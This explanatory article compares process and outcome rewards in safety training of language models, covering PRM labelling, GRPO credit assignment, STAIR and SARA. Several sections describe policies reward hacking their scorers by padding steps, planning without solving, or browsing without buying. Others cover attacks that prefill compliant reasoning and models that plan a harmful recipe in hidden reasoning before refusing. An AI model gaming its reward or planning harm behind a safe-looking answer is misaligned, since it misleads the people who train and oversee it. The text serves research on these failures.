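# Process reward models and outcome rewards in safety training: what they cost and whether a reward model is needed

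## What do process reward, outcome reward and reward-model-free training mean?

An outcome reward scores a language model's finished answer. A process reward scores the individual reasoning steps that led to the answer, or the reasoning as a whole, separately from the answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes responses, each response is scored, and the model is changed to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In safety training, the scores should favour responses that withhold help with serious harm and still answer harmless questions.

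The scores commonly come from a second language model, called the reward model. Developers have to train it on labelled data and then keep it in memory while they train the first model. Reward-model-free methods load no separate learned scorer during training, which makes them cheaper to run. The choice of what replaces the reward model greatly affects how much money they save and whether the resulting models are as safe.

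### How reinforcement learning uses a score

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats this until the response is complete. A complete response is called a rollout, and the reward is the score given to it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the basic update as the direction in which the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) would move to make the sampled text more likely, multiplied by a measure of how good the text was. A positive measure makes the text more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. At this stage the policy learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from examples of correct responses, so a flaw in the scoring directly affects what it learns.

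"Good" here usually means better than expected, and the common algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to predict future reward from the text so far, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in that paper) and compares each rollout's score with the group's average, so it needs no critic.

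Both algorithms normally also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Training penalizes the policy more the further its probabilities move from those of the reference model. This penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### The reward model

A few lines of code can check the answer to a sum against the correct one. No such code exists for deciding whether a reply about medication doses is suitably careful, so developers train a model to imitate human judgment, usually from people's comparisons of replies.

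OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs of responses. The researchers then took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into next-token probabilities, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and response together. In the usual design, that number comes from the last token of the response, and, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out, developers discard the outputs at all earlier tokens.

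A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores a clear refusal 2.0 and an evasive half-answer 0.5. The formula converts the gap of 1.5 into a 0.82 probability that a labeller would pick the refusal. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller picked the refusal, which leads to a small correction, and 1.70 if they picked the half-answer, which leads to a correction several times larger.

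The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would not change the result. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written responses averaged zero.

A reward model trained on human labels imperfectly copies the judgments of particular people following particular instructions. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others with 69.6 percent accuracy. For safety, the instructions matter at least as much as the labellers, because human labels alone don't make a reward model score safety. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the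 final evaluation.

Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Some developers prompt a general language model to grade responses instead of training a model specially for it. This judge model takes up memory like any other reward model.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a user might ask how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. The policy first notes what the user wants, then recalls which products react, then works out the proportions, and in the fourth step concludes that it should decline. Its answer is a polite refusal.

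An outcome reward scores only the refusal, and the score is high, say 0.95 out of 1. A process reward scores each of the four steps, which might get 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. These can be combined into a single number in different ways. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the step probabilities together, which here would give 0.007. A plain average would give 0.475 and make the reasoning look middling.

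The two kinds of reward also act on different parts of the text. Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts for the gas request: one refuses without any planning, one plans and then refuses, and two give the recipe. If their outcome scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the outcome version of *DeepSeekMath*, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's value, so the tokens in which the policy worked out the proportions get the same +1 as the refusal. In the process version, each token receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so low scores on the two bad steps can make their text less likely. The user sees a refusal in either case, and whether the hidden plan makes the model less safe is an empirical question.

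A reward model that scores whole responses is an outcome reward model (ORM), and one that scores reasoning step by step is a process reward model (PRM). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "ORM" more narrowly, for models that predict at each token whether a solution will end in the correct answer, and treats Bradley–Terry models as a separate class. The wider sense is more useful for safety, where there is often no single correct answer to predict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional alignment as largely dominated by ORMs in this wider sense.

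### Origins in school mathematics

The distinction entered language-model research through work on arithmetic. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two forms of supervision on grade-school word problems. One of its examples resembles the refusal above. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model reached the correct answer, 12, but its solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day", an error that a check of the final number alone would not penalize.

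Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels, and found that the PRM picked out correct solutions more reliably than the ORM. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the result as good news for safety. It argued that process supervision directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, which should also make the reasoning easier to read, while outcome supervision may reward an unaligned process and is harder to scrutinise. It added that safety methods sometimes make a model less capable, an effect known as the alignment tax, and that developers under competitive pressure may refuse to adopt such methods. In mathematics the tax was negative, since the supposedly safer method also performed better.

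Only the claim about the alignment tax was backed by measurements. Lightman and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions; they used reward models only to choose among finished solutions. The experiment therefore couldn't show how process rewards affect a policy's reasoning, and OpenAI said nobody knew how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

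Uesato and colleagues did train policies, and they gave a reason to expect a wider gap between process and outcome rewards outside arithmetic. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can help earn a good rating, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction. The gas example fits their reasoning, since a model can plan a recipe and still refuse. They also warned that written reasoning may not represent the computation inside the network, and a process reward can only score what the model writes. Neither team tested harmful requests.

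### What is judged, and where the judgment comes from

Outcome-based training can still use a reward model. It is often taken to mean training without one, perhaps partly because a program can check the answer in mathematics, while checking steps generally requires a person or a trained model. But an ORM is a stored model just as a PRM is, so switching from scoring steps to scoring answers does not by itself remove a model from memory. Switching from PPO to GRPO does not necessarily remove the reward model either. PPO with a reward model uses four networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. GRPO drops the critic, but *DeepSeekMath* kept a reward model for both its outcome and process versions.

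The judgment can also come from a rule. In Uesato and colleagues' Final-Answer RL, the policy generates 96 solutions to each problem, a string comparison removes those with the wrong final number, and the policy trains on the rest. Their PRM-RL instead uses a process reward model (PRM) at each step. The policy generates 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picks the best, and the policy later trains on the resulting solutions.

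The training signal can also come from preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on these pairs without first fitting a reward model to them. The pairs don't have to be whole answers. STAIR, a safety method from 2025, applies the same idea to pairs of reasoning steps, which gives the policy a process signal without using a reward model during the update.

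| What is judged | Stored reward model | Rule | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | InstructGPT's PPO training | Final-Answer RL | DPO |
| Reasoning | PRM-RL | Language-consistency reward in DeepSeek-R1 | STAIR |

The cell for rules that score reasoning is the hardest to fill. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable way to check intermediate steps by program, so they paid people to do it. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a simple rule that rewarded the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language. This makes the reasoning tidier, but it would not catch the gas recipe. Formal proof checkers can judge some steps properly. FOVER, a system in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, uses them to label errors, but the labels are then used to train a PRM, so the method still needs a reward model.

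The categories can also overlap before training starts. A person, a rule, or a large judge model that runs once must first decide which text in each preference pair is better. Training on the finished pairs still counts as reward-model-free because no scorer is loaded while the policy is being updated, but the judging adds a cost before training. A reward model can also be built from a rule. *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model on labels produced by checking answers with a rule, so the model was a learned extension of that rule. A cost comparison that counts only the final training run will miss these earlier costs.

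## How is a process reward model trained, and what do its labels cost?

A PRM is expensive to build because every step needs a label, and a simple program can rarely supply one. Researchers have cut this cost sharply since 2023, partly by changing what a label means. Some labels record whether a step is correct, and others record whether it tends to lead to a good answer. The two kinds of label usually match in mathematics but can differ in safety training.

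### Building the model

Developers first split the reasoning into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. For an agent, which acts in an environment over many turns, a step can be one action and the environment's response. Ordinary text has no such boundaries, and a bad split can ruin training. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cuts each response at five points where the policy is especially uncertain about its next token. These points often fall on words such as "however". With these cuts, a policy of 1.5 billion parameters solved 64.4 percent of the competition problems in the MATH500 test, compared with 29.8 percent with evenly spaced cuts and 2.4 percent with random cuts.

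Each step then gets a label, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the developers train a language model to predict it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) places a special marker after each step and replaces the layer that normally predicts the next token with a small classifier head. The head takes the network's internal state at each marker and outputs two numbers, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". If these are 2.0 and −0.2, the standard conversion turns the gap of 2.2 into a probability of 0.90 that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues kept the ordinary output layer and trained the model to predict a label as the next token. Both designs score all the steps of a finished solution in a single pass.

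In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first trained only the model's head, for three passes through the data. They then trained every parameter for one more pass, at one-hundredth of the learning rate.

The usual training loss for a step with label y and predicted probability r, as Zheng and colleagues give it, is

loss = −[y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r)]

Suppose a policy is asked what 12 pens cost if a shop sells packs of three for £2. It writes four steps: 12 pens make 4 packs; each pack costs £2; 4 × 2 = 6; the pens cost £6. The PRM scores them 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.30. The first two steps are correct and the third is wrong, so their losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.22. Had the PRM given the third step 0.90, its loss would have been 2.30 and the correction much larger. The fourth step follows correctly from a wrong number, so its label is ambiguous, which is why labelling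 in many datasets stops at the first error.

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. The table shows the faulty solution next to a correct two-step solution.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, four steps | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| Correct, two steps | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

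The sum ranks the wrong solution higher because it is longer. The product slightly favors shorter solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, less than the 0.64 from two steps at 0.80. The choice between product and minimum hardly matters when the PRM only picks the best of many finished solutions, but it matters far more once a policy trains on the scores. When picking among finished solutions, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2 percent of problems right with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum.

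### Human labels

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected and released. It holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution. The team gathered nearly 1.1 million labels but discarded about 300,000, mostly quality-control items and steps that labellers couldn't finish. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75 percent of a 30-question test.

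Two decisions reduced the labelling work. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. Without an answer key, they would have to look for the first mistake even to judge a whole solution, so labelling steps up to that point takes about as much work as a careful verdict on the solution. The team also showed labellers mainly solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, since each was sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the labellers, each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Because of this selection, only 14 percent of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73 percent of the labelled steps are correct.

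### Labels from continuations and judge models

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with sampling, a technique known as Monte Carlo estimation. A second language model, the completer, takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it eight times. A program compares each final answer with the known correct answer. If three of the eight are right, the step's soft label is 3/8, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Its hard label is 1, because at least one answer was right. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained its PRM on the hard labels, which fitted a standard training pipeline and worked about as well as the soft ones.

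Hard labels from four continuations were right for 86 percent of the 160 steps that the team also labelled by hand. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because each extra attempt is another chance to recover from a mistake by luck. If 5 percent of continuations from a wrong step still reach the right answer, the step has a 19 percent chance of being mislabelled as correct with four continuations and a 34 percent chance with eight.

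Labelling steps with continuations saves human labour but takes a lot of computing. To label 100,000 ten-step solutions with eight continuations per step, the completer must generate 100,000 × 10 × 8 = 8 million continuations. An ORM trained on the same solutions needs 100,000 outcome checks. If the continuations keep to the original length, each one from the first step adds nine steps, each one from the second adds eight, and so on. The total is 8 × 45 = 360 new steps per solution, 36 times the number in the original. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the computing demand is high but consider it far cheaper than human annotation.

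A developer can also ask a general language model whether each step is right. The judge model reads the solution and writes no continuations, but the labels can only be as accurate as the judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus 79.3, while o1-mini, an older model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9.

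### Cutting the label cost

Several methods from 2026 need few labels or none. One of them, uPRM, by Gadetsky and colleagues, uses no human labels and no answer key. It scores guesses about where a solution first goes wrong. For the pen problem, the guess "step three" is written as a text with a plus sign after each of the first two steps and a minus sign after the third. The researchers feed this text to an ordinary language model and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the signs. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of −0.84. The guess "no error" needs a plus sign after the third step, which has a probability of only 0.4, so its score is lower, at most −1.24.

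The researchers put several solutions into one text, so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones, and then trained a PRM by reinforcement learning to choose high-scoring positions. The joint score could become very high when every solution in the text had the same label, so they had to add a correction.

A 14-billion-parameter uPRM, trained on the PRM800K solutions without their labels, reached an F1 of 58.3 on ProcessBench's easiest part and 39.8 on its hardest, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the same model used as a judge. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on the human labels. When used to choose the best of eight solutions, uPRM averaged 60.1 percent correct and the PRM trained on human labels averaged 60.0 percent. uPRM still finds errors less reliably than the best supervised PRMs.

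TIPS, the method of Fan, Cong and colleagues, trains a generative PRM using only outcome labels. The model writes a critique of a solution, labels each step, and then judges whether the whole solution is right. The reward is 1 if that final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote, including the step labels. Checking the steps carefully tends to produce the right verdict, so careful checking becomes more common even though it is never graded directly.

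The training set had 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, compared with 800,000 step labels in PRM800K. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench from the same paper, grouped by base model because scores from different base models aren't directly comparable.

| Base model | Source of the training signal | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 |
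| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None, prompted as a judge | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Continuations (SCAN) | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3,200 outcome labels (TIPS) | 77.7 |

A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at greater length reached 85.2 with TIPS. Earlier methods also started from outcome labels, including the implicit PRMs that Yuan, Li and colleagues describe in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2025). However, an implicit PRM trained from the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct model on the same 3,200 solutions scored only 26.7. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* (2026) also starts from outcome labels, but it treats the quality of each step as unknown and links the steps to the outcome through a formula that gives low-scoring steps more weight.

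Continuation labels do poorly in the table, yet Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their continuation labels chose correct MATH solutions more reliably than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to having four times as much data, written by models similar to the ones under test. The rest of the difference may come from the labels themselves, because labels based on the answers a step leads to are better suited to picking solutions with right answers than to locating mistakes.

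DM-PRM trains no PRM. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) send each record of an agent's actions, including whether the attempt succeeded, to Jev 1.13, a closed commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. They ask it whether each step made progress toward completing the task. For each task, they subtract the average step score from each step's score, divide by the standard deviation and add the result to the advantage that GRPO computes from the outcome.

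This helps most early in training, when every attempt at a task may fail and GRPO has no differences to learn from. In the first round on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, every attempt failed on 9 of 16 tasks. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy completed 90.0 percent of chores in familiar rooms, against 66.3 percent with GRPO alone. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success rose from 59.1 to 72.2 percent. The step scores cost less than $20 per training run and took under 2 percent of the training time. Using a frontier language model as judge would have cost tens to hundreds of times more. DM-PRM is not reward-model-free in any useful sense, because every update depends on a learned scorer, even though it runs on someone else's machines and not the developer's.

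### Process and outcome rewards in mathematics

Early comparisons of process and outcome supervision gave mixed results. Uesato and colleagues found that the two led to similar final-answer error rates on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, on which their PRM chose a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, their ORM 63.8 percent, and a majority vote among the solutions 61.3 percent. They attributed the disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of supervision.

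The two reward models in that comparison had different training data, so the team ran a second experiment in which a large PRM labelled identical sets of solutions for smaller models. Process supervision produced better results at every data size. ORMs trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions also did better than ORMs trained on answer checks, because an answer check accepts solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Some of the apparent weakness of outcome supervision therefore came from checking only the final answer.

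The gap between the ORM and the PRM was smaller when Wang and colleagues used them to train policies with PPO rather than to select finished solutions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, started at 77.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and reached 81.8 percent with the ORM and 84.1 percent with the PRM. On the harder MATH problems, it rose from 28.6 percent to 31.3 percent with the ORM and 33.0 percent with the PRM.

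*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) found a much larger difference, though its comparison used no PRM. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO. A program compared each step with the calculations in a reference solution, and the process reward was the share of steps that matched.

| Reward | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
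| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |

These figures come from single training runs, so the order of the closer results could be chance. The "process only" reward also partly rewarded correct answers, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer. The detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that process rewards lead to sounder reasoning. On 45 questions, 22 percent of the process-only model's reasoning chains were logically well formed, compared with 40 percent for outcome-only training and 56 percent before any training. Its chains were also the furthest from the reference length. The policy had learned to produce many steps that matched the reference, padded with repetition and contradictions.

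### How policies exploit step scores

This is a mild form of reward hacking, and PRMs are prone to more serious forms. During training, the policy writes text that the PRM has never seen, and it will produce more of any kind of step that scores well without helping to solve the problem.

Cheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to how reinforcement learning normally credits a step, which is by adding its own reward to all later ones. In the invented example below, the policy spends two steps planning, does one correct calculation and then makes a mistake. Scores range from negative for bad steps to positive for good ones.

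| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plan | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3. Correct calculation | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 5. Conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

When each step is credited with the sum of the scores from that point on, planning becomes more likely and calculating less likely, even when the calculation is correct. Policies trained this way learned to plan and never solve the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, instead credits each step with the lowest score from that point on, and gives no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. Every step up to the mistake becomes less likely, and a long run of pleasant-sounding steps gets no extra credit. PURE matched the results of training on checked answers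 in about 30 percent as many training steps.

The minimum didn't end the reward hacking. Some policies wrote their whole response as one step or wrote no steps at all, and each problem needed its own fix. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the training data helped further. But the checker accepted some long, repetitive responses as correct, and these could ruin a training run within five updates.

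Ding and colleagues describe a different failure. If the early steps of a solution score below average, training makes them less likely, and the policy then rarely reaches the good steps that come after them. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on process scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. Their remedy, PRPO, shifts every step's credit by the outcome:

credit = (step score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome − group average)

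If half the rollouts in a group are correct, a mediocre step that scores 0.3 gets −0.19 in a correct solution and −1.19 in a wrong one, so a weak but necessary step loses little when the answer is right. On MATH500, this method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 61.2 percent under plain GRPO to 64.4 percent. PURE reached 64.2 percent in the same test, and adding the average step score to the outcome reward reached 64.0 percent, so most of the gain came from using a PRM at all. The PRM, which was larger than the policy, lengthened each training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

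More accurate labels don't necessarily protect against reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a PRM trained on human labels, and the PRM collapsed within 50 updates. The same model trained to the end on uPRM's scores with no sign of hacking. With a general-purpose model of the same size, both PRMs eventually failed. They could not fully explain the difference.

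Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. Fan, Zheng and colleagues replaced their yes/no model with a rule that approved any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent looked around and checked its inventory more and more often, which satisfied the rule but did not help it finish the chores. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11.4 percent of familiar rooms, against 37.1 percent with no step scores and 72.1 percent with the yes/no model. Careless use of the yes/no model's scores also caused problems on WebShop, where an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong things. Purchases scored below average, so the agent learned to browse without buying, and the researchers had to compare purchases only with other purchases.

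### Harmful steps with harmless endings

In mathematics, a continuation label is misleading when the solution recovers from a bad step. Such recoveries may be common in safety training. For example, a model might work out the proportions for a poisonous gas and then decline to share them. If seven of eight continuations from that step end in a refusal and one gives the recipe, the step's soft label is 0.875 and its hard label is 1. A PRM trained on these labels would score working out the recipe as a good step. The hard label would still be 1 if only one of the eight refused. The more reliably the completer refuses, the more often harmful planning will be labeled as good.

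*Rewarding Progress* (2025) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the likelihood of success. If success means refusing, a harmful plan that leaves a refusal as likely as before would earn zero, so it would no longer be rewarded but would not be penalized either.

TIPS has a related limit. Fan, Cong and colleagues show mathematically that outcome rewards teach a model about steps only to the extent that the correctness of the steps determines the correctness of the outcome. Steps largely determine the outcome in mathematics but less so in agent tasks, where TIPS improved first-error detection by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. When a refusal follows a harmful plan, the verdict "harmless answer" is correct whether or not the model noticed the plan, so the outcome reward teaches the model nothing about the plan.

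People and judge models can assess the step itself if the instructions ask about harm. DM-PRM's question about progress would not work, because calculating the proportions is progress toward making the gas.

A program can check a continuation in mathematics by comparing two numbers, but harmlessness has no answer key, so a person or a judge model has to read each continuation. For 100,000 solutions of ten steps, with eight continuations per step, that means 8 million readings in addition to generating the continuations. The same judge could instead assess every step directly with 1 million queries, or with 100,000 if it labels all the steps of a solution at once.

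## Does rewarding the reasoning make a model safer than rewarding the answer alone?

Rewarding the reasoning makes the reasoning safer but does not reliably make the answers safer. The tests so far used open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. A search agent's answers became clearly safer, a chatbot's became a little safer, and answers became slightly less safe in the study that rewarded safe reasoning most directly.

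Methods also differ in how they reward reasoning. STAIR trains on individual steps but values each one by the final answers it leads to. SARA judges the reasoning itself but gives each response a single score, which raises or lowers the probability of the whole text.

### STAIR: training on steps, judging answers

Many models refuse requests without reasoning about the risk, and attackers can often get around this by disguising a request. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to reason about the risk instead. They first had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to 20,000 prompts, half about safety and half general, as titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. They then fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, on these examples.

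The next stage is a tree search. The root of the tree is the user's request, and each branch is a possible next step. The model picks a promising line of reasoning, samples several ways to continue it, and follows one until it reaches a final answer. The same model then rates that answer for helpfulness (H) and safety (S), each from −1 to 1. The search combines the ratings into one reward and passes it back to every step on the path:

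R = S·H + 2S

This equals S × (H + 2), and the bracket always lies between 1 and 3. A safe answer therefore always earns more than an unsafe one. More help raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one. For the request to make a poisonous gas, invented ratings might give these rewards:

| Final answer | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete recipe | 0.9 | −0.9 | −2.61 |
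| Vague hints | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.62 |
| Bare refusal | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Refusal with advice on safe storage | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.07 |

Suppose the search tries two continuations of the same first step. In one, the model considers who could be hurt, which leads to the two refusals, with an average reward of 1.58. In the other, the model recalls which products react, which leads once to a bare refusal and once to the recipe, with an average reward of −0.77. The two continuations form a preference pair, and step-level DPO uses it to make the better one more likely after that first step and the worse one less likely.

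STAIR's step values have the same weakness as continuation labels. The step that recalls the reactive products would have earned 2.07 if it had always led to the refusal with storage advice.

To test the value of step-level training, the team built different training sets from the same search trees, with the same number of examples in each. StrongReject scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The test requests were harmful requests disguised by two attack methods. XSTest here is the share of plainly harmful requests that the model refused, and AlpacaEval is the share of its answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's.

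| Training of Llama after the first stage | StrongReject | XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 85.5% | 31.2% |
| Imitation of good full responses | 0.622 | 87.0% | 28.1% |
| DPO on full responses | 0.666 | 92.5% | 32.9% |
| DPO on steps | 0.696 | 94.0% | 34.5% |

Step-level DPO beat full-response DPO on every measure, but by only 0.03 on StrongReject. Repeating the process helped more. After each round of training, the improved model searched again and produced new pairs, and its score rose from 0.696 to 0.797 and then to 0.880. A single round with all the prompts gave 0.734, and training three times as long on the first round's data gave 0.675. Fresh data from a better model therefore added about 0.15, five times the gain from splitting responses into steps. None of these comparisons included three rounds of full-response DPO, so much of the final score might be attainable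 without step-level pairs.

The search trees also supplied better and worse partial solutions of equal length, which the researchers used to train a PRM. They then used the PRM while the finished model was answering. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps, the PRM scores the reasoning so far, and only the best candidates continue. This raised the StrongReject score from 0.880 to 0.939, about level with the 0.936 of Claude 3.5, then a leading commercial model, but it required generating several times as many steps. Letting the PRM choose among complete responses also added about 0.06, so using it at every step had no clear advantage over using it only at the end.

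*META-IR* (Miraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates the reasoning as well as the answer by adding a term for reasoning quality to a reward like STAIR's. After three rounds of training, attacks on its Llama model succeeded 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for STAIR. However, the STAIR model in this comparison had completed only the first stage of training and none of the three rounds. Attacks on META-IR's own first-stage model succeeded 25.4 percent of the time, so most of the difference arose in training that the STAIR model never received, and the comparison can't show what the new term contributed.

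### Unsafe reasoning behind safe answers

A reward that sees only the answer could leave a model that plans harm and then politely declines. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often this happens. They used three scores:

- **Safety-aware reasoning** is the share of responses whose reasoning has at least one sentence that recognises the request as harmful and, for that reason, refuses, stops or changes course.
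- **Answer safety** is the share of final answers that a safety classifier accepts.
- **Consistency** is the share of responses in which the reasoning and the answer are both safe or both unsafe. Reasoning counts as safe here if it has a safety-aware sentence or if the classifier accepts it as a whole.

The table shows how often reasoning and answer disagreed on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject. In the attack condition, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reasoning so that the reasoning starts by complying.

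| Model | Disagreement, ordinary prompts | Disagreement, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 8B | 2.6% | 33.2% |
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Zhou and colleagues call the disagreement "deceptive safety alignment", but the score does not measure intent to deceive. High consistency also does not mean that a model is safe, because a model that always planned harm and always delivered it would be perfectly consistent. Under attack, the 14B model was consistent 74.4 percent of the time, but only 53.7 percent of its answers were safe.

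The score also misses some harmful reasoning, because a single safety-aware sentence is enough for the reasoning to pass, whatever came before it. In the gas example, the policy works out the proportions and then concludes that it should decline. Zhou and colleagues' method would count that reasoning as safe.

They blame answer-only rewards for the disagreement between reasoning and answers. In three models, the internal states for harmful and harmless requests were much further apart just before the answer than just before the reasoning. They take this to mean that training had concentrated the recognition of harm at the answer. But gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern, with the distance growing from 15.2 to 64.1, and its reasoning and answers almost never disagreed, so the pattern alone can't explain the disagreement. Training the same model with different rewards is a better test of whether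 answer-only rewards cause it.

### SARA against an answer-only reward

The answer-only method in that test was RECAP, which uses reinforcement learning. Half of its training prompts come with a misleading start to the reasoning. For harmful requests, the start comes from a weaker model and leads toward compliance, and for harmless requests, it comes from an overcautious model and leads toward refusal. On these prompts, the model being trained earns a high reward only if it recovers, so RECAP trains the reasoning indirectly while scoring only the final answer.

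SARA, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the same misleading starts and a similar reinforcement-learning algorithm, but gives half the reward for the reasoning:

reward = ½ × (reasoning safety × early recognition) + ½ × answer safety

A safety classifier gives the two safety scores, each from 0 to 1. A judge model reads the reasoning sentence by sentence to find the first safety-aware sentence. The early recognition score is 1 − k/N, where k is the number of sentences before that one and N is the total number of sentences in the reasoning. The score is 0 if no sentence is safety-aware.

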